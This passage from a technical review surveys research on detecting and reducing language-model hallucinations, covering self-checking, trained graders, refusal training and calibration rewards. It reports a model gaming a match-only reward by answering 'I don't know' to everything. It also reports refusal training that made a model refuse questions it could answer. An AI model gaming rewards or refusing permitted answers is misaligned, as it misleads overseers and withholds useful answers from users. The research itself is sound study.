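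independent ones. With 30 biographies of ten claims each and a correlation of 0.3, 300 checked claims are worth about 81. Anyone with a fixed budget for checking should therefore take a few claims from many texts. Fan and colleagues do something similar by sampling at most five claims from each answer, which also stops long answers from dominating the result.

### Invented references

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest early test of self-grading on lists. It used book and article titles because a web search can show whether a title exists. The researchers drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for it in quotation marks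 found a match. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each reached the same result as Bing on at least 99.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in fresh sessions, without any outside help. They used two kinds of question.

The researchers used three versions of a direct question about whether a reference exists. The first contained only the question, the second added that a language model or assistant produced the reference, and the third also included other references for comparison. They asked each version ten times at temperature 1 and used the share of "yes" answers as the grade.

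The researchers used an indirect question, asking the model in three separate sessions who wrote the work. The same model then estimated, from 0 to 100%, how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the average was the grade. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives separately ask each witness to describe what they saw. If the work is real and the model knows it, the three lists should match. An invented title has no author to remember, so the model is likely to make up different names in each session. The method does not check whether the names are correct.

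| Model | Invented titles | Best single kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct (first version) and indirect about equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct (second version) |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct (second version) |

GPT-4's AUROC was 0.887 for the first direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one. Averaging the direct and indirect grades gave the best result for every model. But Agrawal and colleagues describe the methods as ineffective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, and worst for the smallest of these models.

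Direct and indirect questions missed different invented titles. Direct questions tended to fail on titles that sound like they must exist, such as "a survey on" some popular subject. Indirect questions failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Indirect questions also led to real works being rejected when the model couldn't name their authors. Averaging the two helped because an invented title had to both sound plausible and suggest a particular author to pass both checks.

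Agrawal and colleagues print the indirect grades for 30 real and 30 invented titles from each of two models, which allows a rough estimate of how much filtering by grade would help a user. With GPT-4, 21 of the real titles and 3 of the invented ones had a grade of at least 0.5. Given how often GPT-4 invented titles overall, keeping only titles with such grades would leave about 42% of the list and raise the share of real titles from 53% to about 89%. With ChatGPT, it would leave a quarter of the list and raise the share from 40% to about 92%. But the filter would also discard almost a third of GPT-4's real references and over 40% of ChatGPT's. The labels have flaws as well. *Linear logic and its applications* was labeled real because a Bing search had found *Temporal Linear Logic and Its Applications*.

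Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models may invent titles because of how they generate text rather than what they have learned, since the same model can identify many of the titles it invented. This is a reasonable explanation for GPT-4's titles but a poor one for the small models' failures, because their weights apparently didn't contain enough information to tell real titles from invented ones.

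The results are also three years old, and the problem has changed since. In 2026, Fan and colleagues asked models for answers with citations and then read the cited sources. On research questions without web search, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode got the reference wrong in 28% of claims, for example by citing a work that doesn't exist or giving incorrect details. In 74% of claims, the cited work did not fully support the model's statement about it. Web search reduced the first rate to 6% but the second only to 52%. Asking a model who wrote a paper wouldn't detect false statements about the paper's findings.

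### Writing the text again

The indirect question is one way to look for disagreement between a model's answers. SelfCheckGPT, a method from Manakul and colleagues, looks for disagreement between whole passages and needs no questions. The model writes a passage at temperature 0, then 20 more versions at temperature 1. Software compares each sentence of the original with all 20 samples.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. Some measure similarity of wording or check whether multiple-choice questions about the sentence get the same answers from each passage. Another uses a small model trained to detect contradictions. In the version that later studies mostly use, a language model sees one sample and one sentence and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, so the score for sentence *i* over *N* samples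 is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 4 of the 20 samples support "the bridge opened in 1871" and the other 16 don't, the sentence scores 0.8, which suggests it may be false.

This counts a sample that never mentions the bridge as evidence against the sentence, so a true but minor detail can look invented just because the model seldom includes it. The contradiction detector avoids part of this problem because its score leaves out the "neutral" verdict. For a list of minor facts about a small town, asking a specific question about each claim seems better, because every sample then has to address the claim.

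Gupta and colleagues tested the support-checking version in 2025 with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences in these passages that are false. The method scored 0.92 with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen. Manakul and colleagues scored 0.83 using only the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words. GPT-3 also wrote the passages in the 2025 test, so Llama and Qwen were checking another model's text rather than their own.

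Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement between short answers. Software samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, where *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose that of ten answers about the bridge, six give 1874, three give 1871 and one gives 1868. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without the grouping, "1874" and "it opened in 1874" would count as different answers. To use the method on a biography, the software first has to turn each claim into a question, and the wording of that question can introduce further errors.

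### Cross-examination and Chain-of-Verification

Two further methods from 2023 look for contradictions between a claim and the model's answers to related questions. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, modelled theirs on the cross-examination of a witness. An examiner, which can be the same model with a different prompt, writes questions about the claim, and the model that made the claim answers them. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In the paper's opening example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

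The best-known result is for ChatGPT on PopQA, a set of questions built from simple facts such as who directed a film. Running three cross-examinations and taking the majority verdict gave an F1 score of 85.4, while the simpler methods reached at most 65.2. F1 combines the share of rejected claims that are false with the share of false claims that are rejected. The comparison leaves out the score for rejecting every claim. ChatGPT was wrong on 54.4% of these questions, so that score would have been 70.5, higher than any of the simpler methods. The result on TriviaQA is more impressive, because ChatGPT was wrong on only 22.8% of those questions. Rejecting every claim would have scored 37, while cross-examination scored 82.6.

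Repetition may explain a good part of the success. With GPT-3 on questions from a search engine, F1 was 78.0 for the full method, 68.3 without follow-up questions, and 68.5 for a single examination with follow-ups. Cohen and colleagues cite the first two scores to stress the value of follow-up questions, but nearly all of the difference between them seems to come from holding three examinations instead of one.

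The model also answers with its own claim still in the conversation, which encourages it to stay consistent with a mistake. Chain-of-Verification avoids this. The model writes a draft, plans questions to test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft using the answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared a version of the method that plans and answers in one prompt with versions that answer in a new prompt, without the draft. In the "factored" version, each question gets its own prompt.

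When asked to name politicians born in New York, the model included Hillary Clinton in its draft. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list. The model could recall her birthplace but hadn't used it when writing the draft, because a request for names doesn't make it recall where each person was born.

The researchers tested this with Llama 65B on 56 requests for lists of people with a given profession born in a given city. The share of correct names rose from 17% in the drafts to 29% when the model planned and answered its checking questions in one prompt, and to 36% when it answered them in a second prompt. On 55 harder requests based on Wikipedia categories, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 22% with the factored version, in which the model answers each question in a separate prompt.

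Deleting names at random would leave the share of correct names unchanged on average, so the questions helped. In the easier lists, the average number of false names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Most of the remaining names were still wrong. The method did better on 418 questions that each had several short answers. A larger share of the model's answers to these questions were correct, and it gave a larger share of the expected answers. Unlike filtering, rewriting can add a missing answer.

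These checks still rely on what the model has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering.

### A cheaper check from 2025

Writing a passage 20 more times is slow and expensive. Gupta and colleagues built ConFactCheck, which checks only the details most likely to be wrong. Software marks the names, dates and numbers in a text, and a small model writes a question for each. The language model under test answers the questions at low temperature without seeing the original text. GPT-4.1-mini then decides whether each answer matches the original detail, and a mismatch counts as a hallucination.

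If the new answer matches the original detail, the system then looks at the five most likely tokens at each point in that answer and statistically tests whether their probabilities are close to equal. If they are, the model was close to guessing, and the system counts the detail as hallucinated despite the match. This second check raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.56 to 0.66 on one set of questions, but added only 0.01 for Qwen2.5 on another. Like P(True), the check requires token probabilities.

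ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 calls per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT, and took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4 with Llama 3.1. Its accuracy was similar on short questions but lower on the passages about people (0.86 compared with 0.92).

These scores look better than they are because random grades would score high on this measure too. Gupta and colleagues also tested three sizes of Phi-3, a family of small models from Microsoft, and for these they report how often the answers were wrong. The smallest gave wrong answers to 65% of one set of questions, so random grades would score 0.65, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69. Across the three models and three sets of questions, ConFactCheck beat chance by 0.04 to 0.17. Asking about random words instead of names and dates changed the scores by at most 0.02, so most of the useful information apparently comes from simply asking again.

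### False references that return later in a conversation

The methods that use fresh sessions assume that a model is more likely to repeat a mistake when the mistake is in its context. Fan and colleagues provide some recent evidence. Their test has 950 opening questions, and a second model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. The model under test keeps all its earlier answers in context. In the three subjects that required citations, the share of false claims tended to rise from turn to turn. In coding it fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

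For research questions, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the false references in a model's first answer appeared again in its later answers.

| Model | False references in the first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 223 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | 331 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 3.9% |
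| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 433 | 3.7% |

Fan and colleagues interpret this as models building on their own earlier mistakes. The percentages could understate the effect, since a false reference can lead to further errors without appearing again. They could also overstate it, since the model might have invented some of the same references again in a new conversation. Separating the two explanations would require asking the follow-up questions without the first answer in view. The published counts don't include that comparison, so they support keeping the original text away from the grader but don't show how often a fresh instance would make the same mistake.

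### Errors the model repeats every time

Comparing a model's answers with each other can reveal an error only if the answers differ. A model that names the same wrong birthplace for the bridge's engineer in every session will pass SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and ConFactCheck. Cross-examination can still find a contradiction with something else the model says, but not if the model's false statements are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also given a false answer to at least one of the examiner's questions about supporting details.

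Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such errors matter. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They then tested how well several methods separated right answers from each kind of error, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one from trivia and one from science exams. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

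| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best untrained method at detecting errors that vary across samples and the worst at detecting errors that don't. This failure follows almost directly from its definition. If every sample repeats an error, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can only tie with the error or, if its own samples vary, look less certain. If the same samples were used to identify the repeated errors and to compute the entropy, the AUROC on those errors could never exceed 0.5.

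The drop for the other methods is more informative because the definition does not require it. P(True) fell by 0.09 to 0.15 in every combination, but it still beat semantic entropy on repeated errors in seven of the eight. Asking the model whether a claim is true therefore provides some information that asking the question again does not, although neither method is reliable on these errors.

How often a model repeats an error also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1 at temperature 1. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is then 21%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance rises to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent would probably vary at a higher temperature, so repeating a question is less useful for finding errors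 when the temperature is low. Even at temperature 1, an error with a probability of 0.999 would appear in all 15 samples about 99% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. A consistency check therefore finds a smaller share of a better model's errors, even though that model makes fewer of them. On trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors and 0.52 for its repeated ones. With those values, the overall AUROC would be about 0.82 if a quarter of the errors were repeated, and 0.62 if three quarters were.

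Repeated errors are mostly specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time.

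## Training a model to predict what it knows

In tests by Tan and colleagues, a classifier trained on answers marked for correctness handled repeated errors best. Because the marks come from outside the model, they can teach a grader to recognize mistakes that the model's other answers never contradict. Researchers have used such marks to train models to predict whether they will answer correctly, grade finished answers, refuse questions and state their confidence more accurately.

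### Thirty answers to each question

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, from the question alone. For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1, and software compared them with the known answer. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

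The researchers gave the network an extra output, called a value head, which produces one probability instead of a next token. They then trained the head and the rest of the model together. For the question above, training minimises the following loss, where *q* is the predicted probability:

$$-20\ln q - 10\ln(1-q)$$

The minimum is where 20/*q* = 10/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 2/3. The 30 copies therefore have the same effect as a single label of 67%, the share of right answers. This label is only an estimate. With 30 samples, it is typically off by about nine percentage points if the model gets the question right half the time.

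After training, the software reads the prediction at the last token of the question, so it could flag "When did Callow Ferry's bridge open?" before the model has written a date. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, hoping this version would adapt better to new tasks when the prompt included examples. Early experiments showed no major gain.

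### From trivia to other tasks

The researchers trained the 52-billion-parameter model once on trivia alone and once on trivia, Lambada, arithmetic and Python programs. In the table, each pair of figures is the AUROC followed by the Brier score. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of its samples.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
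|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Lambada (missing words) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model gave low predictions to nearly all Lambada passages, including those it could complete. Its Brier score on Lambada was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. On arithmetic, the ranking transferred well but the calibration did not.

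GSM8k is the best test of transfer, because neither version trained on it. The wider training raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, so variety helped even on an unfamiliar task. It also changed the direction of the errors, from mostly underconfident to overconfident. (The Brier scores for GSM8k reveal little, because the model got most of the problems wrong.)

The predictions also changed when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions had come without reference material. The model predicted an 18% chance that it would correctly answer "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average prediction, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to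 find.

When the researchers added hints to maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints from unrelated problems lowered it, so extra text alone doesn't raise P(IK). Misleading hints still fooled the model to some extent. P(IK) therefore measures whether the model is likely to succeed with the text in its prompt, not whether its weights contain the fact.

### Why the label has to come from the model's answers

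Suppose one model gives the right closing year for Callow Ferry's station in 27 of 30 samples, and another in only 3. Their training labels for this question are 90% and 10%. A written description, such as "language models know little about small towns", would give both models the same label and be badly wrong for one of them. To write a better description, someone would first have to measure what each model can answer. The same problem affects attempts to train a model on descriptions of its training data.

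Measured labels can also go out of date. If a developer later fine-tunes the second model on local history, its old label of 10% may no longer be accurate.

Even with accurate labels, the model may learn only how hard questions are in general. Checking whether the learned signal is specific to the model requires a separate test.

### Graders trained on marked answers

P(IK) can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, instead trained graders on questions with proposed answers. They collected about 20,000 answers from 16 datasets, marked each one right or wrong, and tested three designs on Llama 2 and Mistral models:

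- **A probe.** A small network reads the model's internal activity at its last layer. The model itself doesn't change.
- **Adapters.** Training also adjusts a small set of added weights, so the model's internal activity can change to suit the task.
- **Adapters with a question.** The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and training teaches the model to choose between two labels for "no" and "yes".

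The adapters with a question worked best. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but it wasn't enough when models had to write their own answers. About 1,000 marked answers were nearly as useful as the full 20,000, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. Someone who wants a grader for one kind of fact could realistically mark enough answers to train one.

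Kapoor and colleagues found that training a grader without a constraint made it overconfident or underconfident, so they added a penalty for moving far from the original model's predictions. The penalty reduced the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% and barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716.

The graders transferred better than P(IK) had. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science. Graders trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on open questions, and vice versa, though those trained on multiple-choice questions had more trouble with the change.

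To find out what the graders had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks. A grader trained on this data can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but nothing about the answers. It still performed as well as the probe, though clearly worse than a grader trained on the real answers. So a fair part of the graders' skill is recognising hard questions, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question, such as 1871 and 1874.

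The researchers also had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with a model's answers and confidence scores on screen. People followed the model more often when a trained grader gave a high score, and mostly ignored random scores. The grader's scores helped the weakest participants most, but had less effect on average accuracy.

### Paired questions in separate conversations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train a model with pairs of questions. In one conversation, the model answers a trivia question. In another, which doesn't include that answer, it replies yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?"

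The model earns one point if its trivia answer is correct and another if its yes-or-no prediction of whether that answer is correct turns out to be right. If the model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, predicting "yes" earns 2*p* points on average, and predicting "no" earns *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. "Yes" is therefore the better prediction whenever *p* is above one half.

The point for correctness helps prevent the model from gaming the reward. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and "no" to every question about its knowledge, so every pair matched. On questions the model would probably get right, the combined reward makes this strategy earn less on average than an honest attempt followed by "yes". But when *p* is below one half, an honest attempt and a deliberate mistake both earn 1 if the model says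 "no", so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep trying.

To train the model, the researchers make copies of it with small random changes *ε* to the weights *θ*, and score each copy on the pairs. They then move the weights towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{F}_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\hat{F}_i$ is how far copy *i* scored above or below the average, in standard deviations, and α sets the step size. The table shows the results on trivia. This d′ uses the usual formula, but *H* is the share of "yes" replies among questions the model answered correctly, and *F* is the share among those it got wrong.

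| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The small models scored about as well as GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95) did without this training. The 1.5B model gives the cleanest comparison because its accuracy hardly changed. The 3B model's accuracy jumped, which is odd. It started below the 1.5B model, so its low starting accuracy was probably due to something other than missing knowledge, such as the form of its answers.

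After training, the 1.5B model output "yes" for 38% of the questions and answered 64% of those correctly, compared with 42% of all questions. But keeping only the answers to those questions would discard about 42% of the model's correct answers.

The improvement carried over to three other question sets without further training. The 1.5B model's d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on one set and from 0.39 to 0.66 on the set with the weakest result. The gains were smaller in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, between 0.14 and 0.21.

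Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was just reacting to famous names. They taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then trained it on the trivia pairs. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they interpret as access to its own knowledge. But the model had trained on half of the questions about these events and got about half right. If the test mixed the two halves, the model could have produced much of this result just by recognising which questions it had seen before.

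The paper argues that ordinary training can't easily link answers from separate conversations. But GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, raised the 1.5B model's d′ to 0.70 and the 3B model's to 0.87. Most of the benefit seems to come from the paired reward, and a smaller part from the random search.

They also ran Kapoor and colleagues' method on the Qwen models. On the 3B model it reduced the calibration error from 73% to 2%, but raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the paired questions. The comparison favours the paired method, because the AUROC appears to be based on the "do you know" question, whereas Kapoor and colleagues train a model to judge a finished answer. Still, the training clearly corrected the level of the grades but did little to improve their order.

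### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer can also train the model to say "I don't know" to questions it tends to get wrong. R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024) estimates which training questions a model can answer from its own knowledge, then trains it to answer those and abstain from the rest.

Meta included a similar step, called knowledge probing, when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. The model wrote a question about a passage from its pretraining data, answered it several times, and judged the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers added a refusal to the training data.

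*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why such training can work. When a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question wrong, its answer tends to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were precise dates, the model is likely to produce a precise date, but if a developer replaces them with "I don't know", the model is more likely to write that.

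It is hard to train a model to refuse only the questions it would get wrong. When Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning to Qwen2.5 1.5B, average precision, the measure that R-Tuning aims to improve, rose from 15% to 93%, but accuracy on trivia fell from 43% to 21%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, which seems likely, the model stopped answering at least half of the questions it had been able to answer.

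After R-Tuning, the model's replies to the "do you know" question matched its results 78.5% of the time, up from 60.4%. But it got only 21.2% of questions right, so always replying that it didn't know would have matched 78.8% of the time. The d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which is slightly worse than chance. R-Tuning doesn't train a model on that question, and this was one small model, so the negative d′ may partly reflect the unfamiliar format. The model's loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to these limitations.

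Refusal training unavoidably removes some correct answers. If a model gets a question right in 40% of samples, refusing to answer it prevents six errors in every ten attempts but also loses four correct answers. That may suit a user who plans to print the answers unchecked, but a user who is willing to check them would rather have the answer with a grade of 0.4 than a refusal.

### Why a squared penalty rewards the true probability

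Ordinary reinforcement learning for factual questions gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

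$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40 and stating 50% scores 0.45.

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *c*, its average would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is above one half. A model would then do best by stating 100% confidence in an answer that is right 51% of the time.

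The reward also needs the term for correctness, because the Brier penalty alone doesn't discourage deliberate mistakes. With only that penalty, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas it would lose 0.21 on average by giving an answer with a 70% chance of being right and stating 70%. Under the combined reward, the deliberate mistake scores 0, while an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average if the model states that probability, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

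Some penalties that are lowest on average when *q* = *p* lack this property. One is the logarithmic penalty, which is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With this penalty, an honest answer that is right half the time would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with *q* = 0 would score 0. The deliberate mistake would score higher than any honest answer less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for penalties with a suitable upper bound, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

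*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different tolerances for risk. Suppose a user keeps an answer only if the model's confidence *q* exceeds a threshold *t*, then gains 2(1 − *t*) if the answer is right and loses 2*t* if it is wrong. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average payoff is 2*qc* − *q*². A model that maximizes this average is therefore useful both to someone who keeps only claims with confidence above 0.9 and to someone whose threshold is 0.5.

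### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires information from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so that some questions were much harder than others. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, maths and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
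|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate trained grader | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had the same AUROC and calibration errors as a model that always stated 100% confidence would have. Its stated confidence apparently no longer carried any information about whether its answers were correct. Adding the Brier penalty made the confidence informative again, with almost no loss of accuracy.

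On questions outside HotpotQA, the model's calibration error was still 0.21, and it often assigned contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA it was nearly perfectly calibrated but still not a strong judge of individual answers, since its Brier score of 0.21 was only about 11% better than the 0.235 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy.

The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. When the model trained only for correctness wrote the same kind of analysis, its error was 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

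Other researchers have adapted the idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning, and proves that this score is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the confidence token closest to the true chance of success. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the reward of Damani and colleagues and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

In a second experiment, on maths, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning and 47.8% before any training. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

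### When new facts damage old ones

A developer might try to avoid the problem by fine-tuning the model on the missing facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects the facts a model already has. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

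The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then declined. A straight-line fit describes the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

The two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, out of *N* in the set. If half the set is unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%, although every fact in the set is true.

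In the extreme case, after the model had fully learned a set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered just 56% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. Stopping the training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts in the training set. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

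Fine-tuning a model on unknown facts can make it forget facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues found better support for interference between similar names as the cause than for a general habit of answering without knowledge. When they taught the model invented facts about places with realistic names, it forgot facts about real places. It forgot almost nothing when the invented places had random codes for names, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases. Kang and colleagues' finding can still be right, since it concerns questions the model couldn't answer in the first place.

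Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the loss of old facts to about two points, and the model still learned the new ones. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old facts into the new training data helps only partly.

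### Training on the model's own claims

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends Gekhman and colleagues' work from short answers to longer texts. The researchers fine-tuned models either on reference texts or on claims the models had written. They filtered these claims by checking them against the references or by using a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The table gives the results for biographies written by Mistral 7B.

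| Training text | Share of claims true | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference biographies | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own claims, random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own claims that the references support | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own claims worked best, even though the reference biographies were more accurate. In Llama 2's plot summaries, 47% of claims were true before this training. Training on reference texts reduced that share to 26%, while training on claims that the probe accepted raised it to 59%. For these summaries, though, checking the claims against the references worked just as well as using the probe.

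Much of the improvement for Mistral came from writing less. A random selection of its own claims alone raised the share of true claims from 30% to 53%. With the probe, false claims in a typical biography fell from roughly 44 to between 2 and 3, but true claims also fell, from about 19 to 8, and the model refused to write 29% of the biographies.

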